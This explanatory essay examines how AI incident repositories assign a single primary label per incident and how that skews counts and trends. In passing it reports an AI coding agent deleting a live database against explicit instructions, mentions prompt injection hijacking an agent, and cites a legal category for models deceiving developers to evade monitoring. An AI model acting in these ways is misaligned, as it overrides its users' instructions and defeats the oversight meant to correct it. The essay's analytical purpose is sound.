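# How single-label coding of AI incidents shapes the lessons institutions learn

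## What is a primary label, and why do incident records have one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or, under some definitions, to a near miss. Several organisations keep incident repositories, whose records others can search, count and learn from. To count incidents by type, someone usually assigns each one a category. An incident's main category is its primary label.

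In January 2025, The New York Times published the story of "Ayrin", a 28-year-old nursing student who had customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend. According to *Incident 1383* in the AI Incident Database, she spent more than 20 hours a week with the chatbot, including 56 hours in one week, and paid $200 a month. When its context window (the limited stretch of conversation that a model can take into account) reset, she had to train it again and felt intense grief.

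The record's label, "overreliance and unsafe use", is sensible, but it isn't the only sensible choice. The conversations included erotic roleplay, which could fall under toxic content, a category that covers pornography. Someone who thinks the product took advantage of Ayrin's attachment might label the case manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. If the model had learned to foster attachment because its training rewarded long conversations, the case would also involve misalignment, which means an AI system acting on goals or incentives that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The record contains no evidence about the training either way, but even if it did, it has room for only one of these four labels.

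### From news report to chart

Different people make the decisions that turn Ayrin's story into a statistic. Journalists choose the event and the facts. An editor at the AI Incident Database, in this case Daniel Atherton, then decides whether the story describes an incident and whether the database already has it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what the editor looks for in an incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The system must also have a causal role, meaning that without it the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way.

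If the story passes, the editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, sets a date, and names the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. Later articles about the same event, such as People magazine's article about Ayrin, go into the existing record. In the database, an article is called a "report" and the editor's account of the event is called an "incident".

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that those of the OECD and the EU AI Act require actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. Two repositories can therefore have different incident totals even before anyone assigns labels.

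The categories come from a taxonomy, a fixed set of defined categories. Outside groups supply the AI Incident Database's taxonomies, and its *List of taxonomies* states that contributors are responsible for them. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) explains that the database hosts several taxonomies and treats none as canonical because reasonable parties will have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. The database does set conditions for entry, and its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for definitions clear enough to resolve disputes about classification.

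Ayrin's label comes from the taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which was built by collecting risks from existing frameworks and sorting them. The current version draws 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The categories were first used to sort other writers' descriptions of what might go wrong, and were only later applied to actual incidents.

A coder is the person or language model that reads the reports and assigns the labels, and here it was a language model. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that calls a Claude model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the risk categories. In the second, it rates how severe the harms were. The project now belongs to a group at MIT, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*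 (2026) confirms that the group required models to select a single category within each taxonomy, so a model coding a case like Ayrin's had to choose one domain.

Finally, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents 1,600 labelled incidents in bar and pie charts, with counts and proportions by domain. Ayrin's case is one of the 1,600, in the slice for human-computer interaction. The 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have both drawn on the tracker's output. Someone who sees that slice there cannot tell which other domains her case could also have been counted under.

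### What "one label" can mean

Each axis of an incident record covers one question about the incident, such as what harm occurred, what caused it or who acted. Single-label coding assigns an incident exactly one category on each axis, while multi-label coding assigns every category that applies. Many incidents fit only one category on each axis, so both methods produce the same record for them. The methods differ on cross-category incidents, which fit two or more categories on the same axis.

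A coder who may choose only one category for an incident that fits several needs a precedence rule to decide between them. Slattery and colleagues used two when they sorted their risks. If a risk fitted several domains, they put it in the "single most relevant category", which leaves the choice to the coder's judgement. If it fitted several levels of a causal factor, for instance because it could arise both before and after deployment, they coded it as "Other". The second rule is easier to apply consistently, but it groups risks that clearly fit two levels with risks that fit none. A stricter rule would rank the categories in advance, so that physical injury, say, always took priority over financial loss. Coders can also follow an unwritten rule, such as habitually picking whatever harm the headline mentions.

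The phrase "one label" covers three arrangements, and they differ in what they throw away.

A coder may assign one category to the whole record. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models read 6,639 incidents, most of them from databases of software vulnerabilities. Each model assigned every incident to one of 20 categories or marked it out of scope, and that choice was the only description the coding gave of the type of event.

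The coder may instead assign one category per axis. Ayrin's record, for example, has a domain and subdomain, plus one value each for the entity that caused the harm (AI), intent (unintentional) and timing (after deployment). This preserves much more information, though each axis still gets only one value. A repository can also mix methods. *RiskNet* (2026) gives each incident one risk level and one causal tag, but as many domain tags as apply.

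The remaining arrangement gives each record one main category and allows others beside it. Ayrin's record would have over-reliance as its primary label and toxic content as a secondary one. This preserves all the assigned categories, provided that the secondary labels stay in the data that other people download. An analyst who charts only the primary labels will get the same results as under single-label coding, but can still look up the secondary ones. With one category per record or one per axis, the analyst would have to return to the original reports to find what else applied.

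Some multi-label schemes have no main category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, for example, links each record within its scope to one or more mechanisms.

### Harm and cause

Labels overlap partly because events are complicated and partly because lists of labels are badly built. The most common fault in these lists is mixing labels for harm, which describe what happened to people, with labels for cause, which describe why it happened. If a hospital form made nurses choose between "broken leg" and "icy pavement", they would have trouble classifying a patient who slipped on ice and broke a leg, even though the case itself is simple.

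The AI Incident Database has separate taxonomies for harm and cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers harm. This taxonomy separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and has categories such as financial loss and human rights violations. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers cause by relating what a system was for and how it worked to the technical reasons it failed.

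Slattery and colleagues found the same division. Some of the frameworks they collected covered how, when or why a risk arises, and others covered the resulting hazards and harms. They could not fit both kinds into one scheme, so they built a causal taxonomy (entity, intent, timing) and a separate domain taxonomy.

The separation is incomplete, though. The domain taxonomy includes exposure to toxic content, which happens to a person, but also lack of robustness, which is a reason for a system to fail, and governance failure, which is a background condition for almost anything. Writers who use the taxonomy disagree on what it classifies. Sidhu and colleagues group it with the harm taxonomies. Mylius describes it as a list of types of risk. He points out that it has no category for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property, so he added a separate severity scale covering ten kinds of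 harm. Mylius's reading fits the definitions better, because a list of harms should have a place for deaths.

This explains much of the trouble with Ayrin's case. Toxic content describes what the chatbot showed her, and over-reliance describes how she came to depend on it. Manipulation, as the MIT taxonomy defines it, means someone using AI to gain an advantage over others. Misalignment concerns why the system behaved as it did. All four labels could apply at once because they describe different aspects of the case. The definition of misalignment even lists manipulation among the capabilities a misaligned system might use.

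Separate axes would remove only that part of the overlap. Ayrin's losses could be both emotional and financial, which belong on the same axis. An incident can also have more than one cause. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, failure and security breaches as ways of looking at an incident, and say that these are not mutually exclusive. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a taxonomy's categories can cover every case without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative.

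Another reason to keep harm and cause on separate axes is that news reports usually describe harm better than cause. Paeth and colleagues note that editors who work from public sources often cannot learn how a system was built or configured, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy deals with this by having coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential". Intangible harms are uncertain too, but a coder who reads about Ayrin can at least see the dependence, though not the training rewards. If coders must choose one label from a list that mixes harms and causes, they will probably choose the better-documented one, which will often be the harm.

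### The case for one label

One good reason to give each incident a single domain is that the domains' shares then add up to 100%, so a pie chart can show them accurately. When records can have several labels, the shares of records can add up to more than 100%. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations responded to incidents, allowed up to five labels per record and ended up with 23,994 labels on 6,893 records, about 3.5 each. A percentage from such data could be a share of the labels or a share of the records, and readers who confuse the two will be badly misled.

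Because each incident has only one primary label, none is counted twice. In one tally of its machine-assigned domains, the AI Incident Database had 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under system safety, failures and limitations. Readers can add these figures to get 544 separate incidents. If some incidents had both labels, the number of separate incidents would be smaller than the sum, and readers could not work it out from the chart.

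A single label also makes trends easier to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of incidents labelled "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" rose year on year between 2021 and 2025. Because each incident has only one label, the rise can't be the result of coders assigning more labels per incident, as it could be under multi-label coding.

Giving every incident the same number of labels removes one source of variation in incident counts, but many others remain. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. No labelling scheme can separate these factors.

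A single label also makes it clear which team should act. When two teams share a case, each can end up waiting for the other. Some rules also attach consequences to the category. Under the EU AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, a serious incident must be reported within 2 days if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within 10 days if it causes a death, and within 15 days otherwise. Someone has to settle the category before anyone knows which deadline applies.

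In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) advises governments to begin with data on AI security incidents and to label it explicitly as such. McGregor argues that governments have long coordinated data on security flaws and that doing so is politically manageable. Collecting data on harm is much harder politically because it raises the prospect of lawsuits against powerful companies. On this view, a clear label helps an incident reach an institution that can deal with it.

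Finally, single-label coding takes less work. A coder who chooses the best fit among the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains makes one decision, while a coder who looks for every subdomain that applies strictly makes 24, because each has to be considered in turn. Checking the work is simpler too. In its pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative could measure agreement on domains as the fraction of incidents for which two raters chose the same one. If the raters had chosen sets of domains, the researchers would first have needed to decide how much credit to give for a partial match. The extra work grows with the number of incidents, and Mylius turned to language models because he expected that number to rise dramatically. The Initiative has nonetheless suggested that future work could score the relevance of all seven domains to each incident, because more than one sometimes applies.

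## Which AI incident records allow only one label?

The main AI incident records all have some axes that take one value and others that take several. The information lost depends on which axes take only one value and which ones people chart and cite. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, an incident has one type of risk but ten kinds of harm rating, and the main published findings are about the type of risk.

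### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database currently applies three taxonomies and still displays an older edition of one of them. These taxonomies allow very different numbers of labels.

CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the harm taxonomy, first used a broad scheme covering harm, cause and the system involved. Coders could list several causes for an incident, but they recorded only one value each for severity and intent. Among the causes, "specification" meant that the system's behaviour didn't match what its designers or operators wanted, "robustness" that a change in its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" that nobody could adequately monitor or control it. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows 118 cause labels, including "unknown", for about 100 incidents, so some incidents must have more than one.

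The second edition of CSET's taxonomy has a separate question for each intangible harm. Under the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, coders decide independently whether an incident involved detrimental content, whether someone was treated differently because of a protected characteristic, and whether rights or democratic norms were violated. Coders also enter the number of deaths and injuries, and can list several sectors and locations. The field for the AI's application area still favors a single label, because coders should pick the principal area when possible, but they may select more.

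*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives an example where separate questions about each type of harm help. The Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. Families lost their benefits and fell into debt, which is a financial loss. The system also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so it disproportionately flagged immigrant families, which is differential treatment. A coder can record both harms without deciding which was worse.

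The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy also leaves room for more than one cause. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known technical failure as one that "almost certainly contributes" to what went wrong, which allows for other contributing factors. Coders attach passages from the news reports to each label and can add comments explaining their choice. The same failure can be known in one incident and only potential in another. For example, distributional bias is a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25.

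The MIT taxonomy is the exception. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the counts for entity, intent and timing each add up to 988, which is what we would expect if every incident has exactly one value on each axis. The entity axis records the "main cause" of the risk, so when a human and a machine both contributed, a coder has to decide which one was the main cause.

Coders can label an incident "Other" if it was intentional in one respect and unintentional in another, which is the rule Slattery and colleagues used for risks. Suppose a scammer clones someone's voice with a product whose maker meant to prevent it. The scammer intended the harm, but the maker didn't. Such cases can't be very rare in a database with so much fraud in it, yet only 12 of the 988 incidents are labeled "Other" for intent, and only 8 for entity. The language model that did the coding seems to have chosen between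 the competing labels almost every time. Perhaps it counted only the scammer's intent, which would be a reasonable precedence rule, but the definition doesn't include one.

### Why the database hosts rival taxonomies

McGregor hosted several taxonomies because reasonable people classify the same incident differently. In October 2020, for example, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed much of the game. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm.

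Coders can also disagree about the kind of incident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter, and a coder using the MIT taxonomy could easily put it under discrimination and toxicity. But *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses Tay as an example of a security incident. McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security matter when a system has guardrails, so getting a hosted model to fulfil a request it is not supposed to fulfil is a security incident. On this view, the label depends partly on what the developer meant to prevent, which a coder can't tell from the harm alone.

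Sidhu and colleagues think rival taxonomies are much less of a problem than rival definitions. A legal definition determines who must do what, so conflicting definitions eventually need reconciling. Taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions, and a repository can use several at once.

This works only if someone applies all the taxonomies, and nobody has. McGregor wrote in July 2021 that CSET had applied its first taxonomy to every incident then in the database. Georgetown students did the work. But the database grew from about 540 incidents in June 2023 to the 1,600 that the MIT tracker now covers. CSET applied its second taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The page for the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy lists one maintainer and one contributor. Even the machine-coded MIT labels on the database's own site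 cover only 988 incidents.

At most 300 of the 1,600 incidents, or 19%, can therefore have labels from all three current taxonomies. The true figure is probably lower, because the other two taxonomies may not cover all of CSET's sample. These incidents are also old, since CSET stopped labeling more than six months before Ayrin's story came out in January 2025. A researcher who wants to compare how the taxonomies treat chatbot companions has few incidents to use.

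Human coding is slow partly because CSET was careful. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection received a further quality check. That is a lot of work for an organisation that doesn't run the database, especially with AI incidents rising 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, as TIME reports.

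The database's managers seem to have learned from this. In their 2025 taxonomy policy, they prefer taxonomies that contributing organisations have already applied across the relevant incidents and intend to keep applying to new ones. They also ask that a new taxonomy not substantially duplicate an existing one. These conditions are sensible, but they favour schemes that a language model can apply with little effort, and the existing example of such a scheme is single-label.

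### How the MIT tracker codes an incident

The tracker codes each incident in two calls to a language model. The second call rates severity using only structured information about the harms found in the first. It omits the original reports because Mylius found that commentary in them contributed to misclassification. This should make the ratings less sensitive to indignant commentary in news reports, but a harm missed in the first call probably has little chance of being rated properly in the second.

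*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes 1,498 incidents in a data export from 10 June 2026. The counts for the seven domains add up to exactly 1,498, so each incident has one domain. The largest domain is malicious actors, with 567 incidents, followed by system safety, failures and limitations, with 314. Human-computer interaction, the domain of Ayrin's case, has 42.

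The export covers harm in much more detail. The model rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, which are physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, environmental damage, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. It gives each kind three ratings, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm it inferred from the description. If a delivery robot knocks someone over, the injury is direct physical harm, and the wages they lose while recovering might be indirect financial harm. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in the whole export.

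The ten harm types can't make up for having only one domain. For example, a scammer might get past a weak filter, produce a fake video of a company director and trick an employee into transferring money. The harm ratings can record the financial loss and the malicious content, but the domain can be only malicious actors or system failure, not both. If the model assigns malicious actors, the harm ratings won't record the weak filter, because none of the ten types describes a way for a system to fail.

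Rating an incident on many types of harm doesn't help if the right type isn't on the list. Ayrin's grief was psychological, and psychological harm is not among the ten types. CSET's first edition listed 18 incidents under psychological harm. The second edition dropped the category and kept a few intangible harms that were common in the database, of interest to policymakers and relatively easy to assess. The tracker's harm scale comes from CSET's work and has the same gap, though the MIT AI Risk Initiative now mentions 13 categories of harm on one page and ten on others.

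The people who run the tracker chose to give each incident a single domain. The taxonomy doesn't require this, since *RiskNet* uses the same MIT domains and lets an incident have several. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also includes a list of possible causes, identified by the model, on the tracker's page for individual incidents, so the record contains more about cause than the causal categories suggest. A reader who opens the record for the fake video might therefore find the weak filter there, even if the domain is malicious actors.

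These classifications can change. The model stores a short justification with each one, so people can check why it assigned one domain rather than another. In June 2026 the tracker used Claude Sonnet 4, and after its pilot study the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. An incident near the boundary between two domains could then change domain even with no new information about it.

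### What the tracker's public charts show

Most readers will see the charts and never download the data. The tracker's chart page lists five findings:

- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up a growing share of incidents.
- Lack of capability or robustness makes up a shrinking share.
- Around half of reported incidents now involve systems for generating video, voice or images.
- The shares of intentional incidents and of incidents caused by humans have both grown.
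- Nearly all incidents happened after deployment.

These findings all concern subdomain, purpose or the three causal axes (intent, entity and timing), and none concerns the harm ratings. Each incident has one value for subdomain and one for each causal axis, and the chart's purpose filter covers only the primary AI purpose.

The page also links to five ready-made charts. One shows the subdomains of incidents that caused severe or catastrophic harm, one divides discrimination and toxicity incidents by whether a human or an AI caused them, and one counts incidents that would be high or unacceptable risk under the EU AI Act. The other two show severity of harm and impact on national security. The charts that use harm ratings take only each incident's highest rating in any category, so an incident with severe financial loss and severe privacy harm looks the same as one with severe financial loss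 alone.

Charting incidents by their highest rating also combines levels from different categories, although Mylius says that these levels are not equivalent and that each scale is meant only to compare incidents within its category. A level 4 for privacy goes in the same bar as a level 4 for physical harm. The chart reduces each incident's ten ratings to one severity label by keeping only the highest.

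Visitors to the tracker can set a severity threshold for each category of harm, and a separate view covers the types of harm. An earlier version had a page for this, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, with findings such as a fall in the number of "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content. But visitors have to choose to see this detail, whereas everyone who reads the written findings sees the single-value axes.

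Giudici and colleagues used all 30 ratings to calculate how concentrated each type of harm is, applying versions of the Gini index, an economic measure of inequality. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. The researchers suggest that these categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities.

The ratings behind that result can be highly concentrated without being severe. In the earlier version of the tracker, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above negligible, and clustering like that at the bottom of the scale could by itself make the ratings look highly concentrated. Still, a researcher couldn't do this analysis with the domains, because they have no category for physical harm or financial loss.

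### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects events from international news, and language models code them. The most important choice is whether to code an event as an incident, where an AI system led to actual harm, or a hazard, where it could plausibly lead to harm. An event can fit both definitions. If a fault in a driver-assistance system injures one person, and thousands of other cars have the same fault, the injury is an incident and the fault in the other cars is a hazard.

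The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out a precedence rule for such cases. A model first classifies the event from a summary, then classifies each article about it. If the articles receive different labels, the most common one becomes the event's label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if the model classifies two of its three articles as hazards. The label for the faulty cars could therefore depend on whether more newspapers led with the injury or with the recall.

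Another model then adds details such as the harm type, severity and affected stakeholders. It works from three articles from different outlets, selected with the outlets' national ranking in mind. The methodology refers to "the harm type" in the singular and gives no rule for events with several harm types.

The monitor adds these details when an event first enters the database, and collects further articles for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Injuries and losses usually make the news at once, but an explanation of the cause may take months. If investigators found that Ayrin's chatbot had learned in training to foster attachment, the monitor might list their finding as a new event with no link to the original one.

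AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that relies on human curators. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, and its definition of an incident includes events that could cause harm as well as those that do. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares the main repositories and lists AIAAIC's coding axes as risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Because risk and harm are separate axes, a curator doesn't have to choose between them, which is an improvement on a list that mixes the two. The comparison doesn't cover how many values each axis can take.

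### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry had 487 records on 5 September 2026. Its compilers were unusually explicit about which fields take only one label. Coders assign each record one route by which the event became public, one level of autonomy and one causal role. They can assign several attack surfaces (the parts of a system involved), safeguards and mechanisms.

For autonomy, coders follow a clear precedence rule: they record the highest level of independent action that the agent showed in the event, regardless of what the product's marketing promised. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Coders labelled the agent "semi-autonomous" because it ran several important commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user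 had given it.

Causal role is harder to code. The AI agent may have acted, the AI may have been the target of an attack, or a person may have acted on the AI's output. A few records only show that someone got an AI to produce a response. The coder must choose only one of these values but can mark the choice as debatable. Almost a quarter of the records (113) are marked this way.

The flag makes the uncertainty measurable. Among the records where the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm. The compilers moved the debatable records into or out of this group in whatever way changed the result most, and found that the share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. The MIT tracker's records include a confidence rating, but it covers the classification as a whole and doesn't identify a domain that was nearly chosen.

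The registry uses ten categories for mechanisms, taken from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. If someone hid instructions in a web page that redirected an agent from its task and made it run malicious code, the incident would count as both goal hijacking and unexpected code execution. The 451 records within the scope of these categories have 964 mechanism labels in total, and 350 of the records have more than one. If each record could have only one label, coders would have had to discard 513 labels, or 53%.

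The registry also keeps a primary label by listing each record's dominant mechanism first, and its published chart counts every mechanism that applies. The curator's labels normally come before those from automatic rules, but 175 records have labels from the rules alone. For those records, an analyst who used only the first label would be relying on the rules' ordering, not a person's judgement about what mattered most.

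People made or settled the other classifications. One curator was responsible for the initial labels, and another person reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so agreement between the reviewer and the curator doesn't show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels.

The table compares the records. For the AI Incident Database's taxonomies, the last column gives the share of the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker.

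| Record | Axes with one value | Axes with several values | Who codes | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: CSET, first edition | Severity, intent | Harm type, cause | Georgetown students | About 100 (6%) |
| AI Incident Database: CSET, second edition | Level of tangible harm, autonomy | Intangible harms (separate questions), sector, location | Two annotators per incident | Nearly 300 (19%) |
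| AI Incident Database: Goals, Methods, and Failures | None evident | Goal, technology and technical failure, each known or potential | Human annotators | At least 74 (5%) |
| AI Incident Database: MIT taxonomy | Domain, subdomain, entity, intent, timing | None | Language model | 988 (62%) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Domain, subdomain, entity, intent, timing, EU risk level | Severity for ten harm types, possible causes | Language model | 1,600 (100%) |
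| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Affected stakeholders; rule for harm type not stated | Language models | All events since November 2024; recoding of older ones under way |
| AIAAIC | Not stated | Not stated; separate axes for risk, harm, sector, system and governance | Human curators | Not stated |
| Agent Incident Registry | Causal role, route to disclosure, autonomy | Attack surface, safeguards, mechanism | Human curator and reviewer; rules for some mechanisms | 487 (100%); mechanisms for 451 (93%) |

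Taxonomies that cover more incidents tend to allow fewer labels for each one. In the AI Incident Database, the human-coded taxonomies allow several labels for harm or cause but, as far as the published counts show, cover less than a fifth of incidents. The tracker covers all incidents but allows only one domain for each. The Agent Incident Registry combines full coverage with multiple labels, but it has fewer than 500 records. A researcher who wants a long time series across all kinds of AI incident will therefore probably use the tracker and be limited to one domain per incident.

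### Legal reporting categories

Laws on incident reporting also contain lists of categories, but these lists determine which events a company must report, while a taxonomy divides incidents that are already in a database. An event qualifies for reporting if it meets any of the listed conditions, and it can meet more than one.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

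- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If an AI system that manages a power grid fails, a region could lose power and a patient on a ventilator at home could die. This single serious incident would fall under at least two of the headings.

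The overlap matters because Article 73 of the Act would give the company 2 days to report the disruption but 10 to report the death. Meeting the shortest deadline also meets any others that might apply, so the company should report the power failure within 2 days. It doesn't need to decide first whether the case is about infrastructure or a death. The danger is that someone files the case internally under "death", looks up the deadline for that category and concludes that the company has more than a week left.

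The shortest deadline also depends on a condition that is hard to judge quickly. Two days after a blackout, engineers may not know whether the disruption is irreversible. A company that waits to find out could miss the deadline, so being unsure of the category is a reason to report early.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has four kinds of "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set them out, they are:

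- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

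This list mixes harms with causes even more than the MIT domains do. Catastrophic harm is an outcome, deception is a behaviour, and the other two combine a cause with an outcome. A model that deceived its developer, escaped control and killed someone would meet at least two of the conditions. Mixing harms with causes would be a serious flaw in a single-label taxonomy, but it's useful in a list of reporting conditions because it covers events that a list of harms alone would miss. Deception is reportable even if nobody has been hurt yet, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

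California also avoids the EU's problem with deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report any of the four kinds of incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The deadline depends on how urgent the danger is, so nobody has to choose a category first.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition, and a developer's obligations depend on the same four conditions. An earlier version of the Act tied reporting to very large harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

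Reporting forms mostly don't reintroduce a single label for cause. Sidhu and colleagues find that the European Commission's template has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves a definite root cause for the final report. The singular wording "the likely cause" might lead a hurried reporter to name only one, but the answer is free text, so the reporter can describe several.

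The OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, is more structured. Reporters indicate whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and the framework has specific categories such as over-reliance, intentional misuse and human error. They can then describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. In Ayrin's case, reporters could record both her dependence on the chatbot and any fault in how its developer trained it.

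Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. Free text also has to be coded before it can be counted, so a regulator that receives hundreds of these reports and wants to know which problems are becoming more common will still have to choose between one label and several.

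## What does a forced choice do to counts and trends?

When each incident can have only one label, a category's recorded count can fall while the problem it describes grows. This can happen even if coders read every report correctly and follow the same rule every year. The size of the distortion depends on how many incidents fit more than one category and which label the rule gives them.

### The counting model

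On any axis, each incident has a set S of categories that apply to it. If a scammer clones a voice to steal money, S might contain only fraud. If a chatbot manipulates a user because its training rewarded the wrong thing, S contains both manipulation and misalignment. Single-label coding uses a precedence rule to select one category from S and leaves the rest out of the record.

For any category c:

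- The true count is the number of incidents whose S contains c.
- The recorded count is the number of incidents for which the rule picks c.
- The hidden share is 1 − (recorded count ÷ true count).

If privacy applies to 50 incidents and the rule picks it for 40 of them, its hidden share is 20%. The formula assumes no labels are wrong. If coders also put "privacy" on 10 incidents that did not involve it, the recorded count would be 50 and the hidden share would seem to be zero.

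Single-label coding keeps one label per incident, so the total share of labels it hides depends only on how many categories apply to the average incident. If the average is two, it hides half the labels. The records in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* have about 3.5 labels each, so keeping one per record would have hidden 71% of them. The rule for choosing which label to keep determines which categories lose the most, but it doesn't change the total.

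### A two-year example

In this invented example, a repository has 50 incidents in year 1 and 70 in year 2, and every incident involves manipulation, misalignment or both.

| | Manipulation only | Misalignment only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 8 | 32 | 70 |

The true count of manipulation incidents rises from 40 to 62, and the true count of misalignment incidents doubles from 20 to 40. The recorded counts depend on which label coders choose for incidents that involve both.

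| Rule for mixed incidents | Recorded manipulation | Recorded misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Record both (true counts) | 40 → 62 | 20 → 40 |
| Manipulation wins | 40 → 62 | 10 → 8 |
| Misalignment wins | 30 → 30 | 20 → 40 |
| Coin toss (expected counts) | 35 → 46 | 15 → 24 |

If incidents involving both manipulation and misalignment are coded as manipulation, recorded misalignment falls from 10 to 8. Someone who saw only the chart would probably conclude that misalignment was rare and becoming rarer, when it was present in 57% of the second year's incidents. If those incidents are coded as misalignment instead, the misalignment counts are correct, but manipulation appears unchanged. If a coin toss decides the label, both categories rise, but by less than they actually did.

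The recorded trend is misleading because the hidden share changes. The recorded count equals the true count multiplied by the visible share, which is 1 minus the hidden share. When coders label incidents involving both manipulation and misalignment as manipulation, the visible share of misalignment falls from 50% to 20%. The true count doubles, so the recorded count changes by a factor of 2 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.8, from 10 to 8.

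A fixed measurement protocol doesn't guarantee a stable bias, which weakens a common defence of imperfect incident data. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more robust than absolute figures, because stable biases cancel out if the protocol stays fixed. Stable biases do cancel out, but in the example the bias grows even though the rule is the same in both years, because more of the incidents are mixed. For a trend to be accurate, the proportion of mixed incidents must also stay the same.

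Their own method largely avoids the problem because it doesn't start from a primary label. An analyst writes a specific question, such as how many conversations per year involved a chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, and a language model searches the incident reports for matches. The same incident can count towards several questions.

### When a ranking survives

Sometimes people need only the order of the categories, for instance to decide which problem to work on first, and the order can be right even when the counts are badly wrong. In year 2, 62 incidents involve manipulation and 40 involve misalignment. If coders label all the mixed cases as manipulation, the chart shows 62 to 8, which greatly exaggerates the gap but keeps the order, whereas labeling them all as misalignment gives 30 to 40 and reverses the order.

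The rule that favours misalignment gave the right order in year 1, when the chart showed 30 to 20. Such a rule gives the right order only while there are fewer mixed incidents than the difference in size between the two unmixed groups. In year 1, there were 10 mixed incidents and the difference was 20. In year 2, there were 32 mixed incidents and the difference was 22, so the rule gave the wrong order.

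A coin toss does better here because it splits the mixed incidents evenly on average, so the expected gap in year 2 is 22, the same as the true gap. Random choice doesn't always work with more categories, because a category that usually occurs alongside several others is chosen less often. If privacy applied to 60 incidents and each of them had two other labels, a random choice would record only about 20 under privacy. A category that was the only label on 30 incidents would then rank above privacy.

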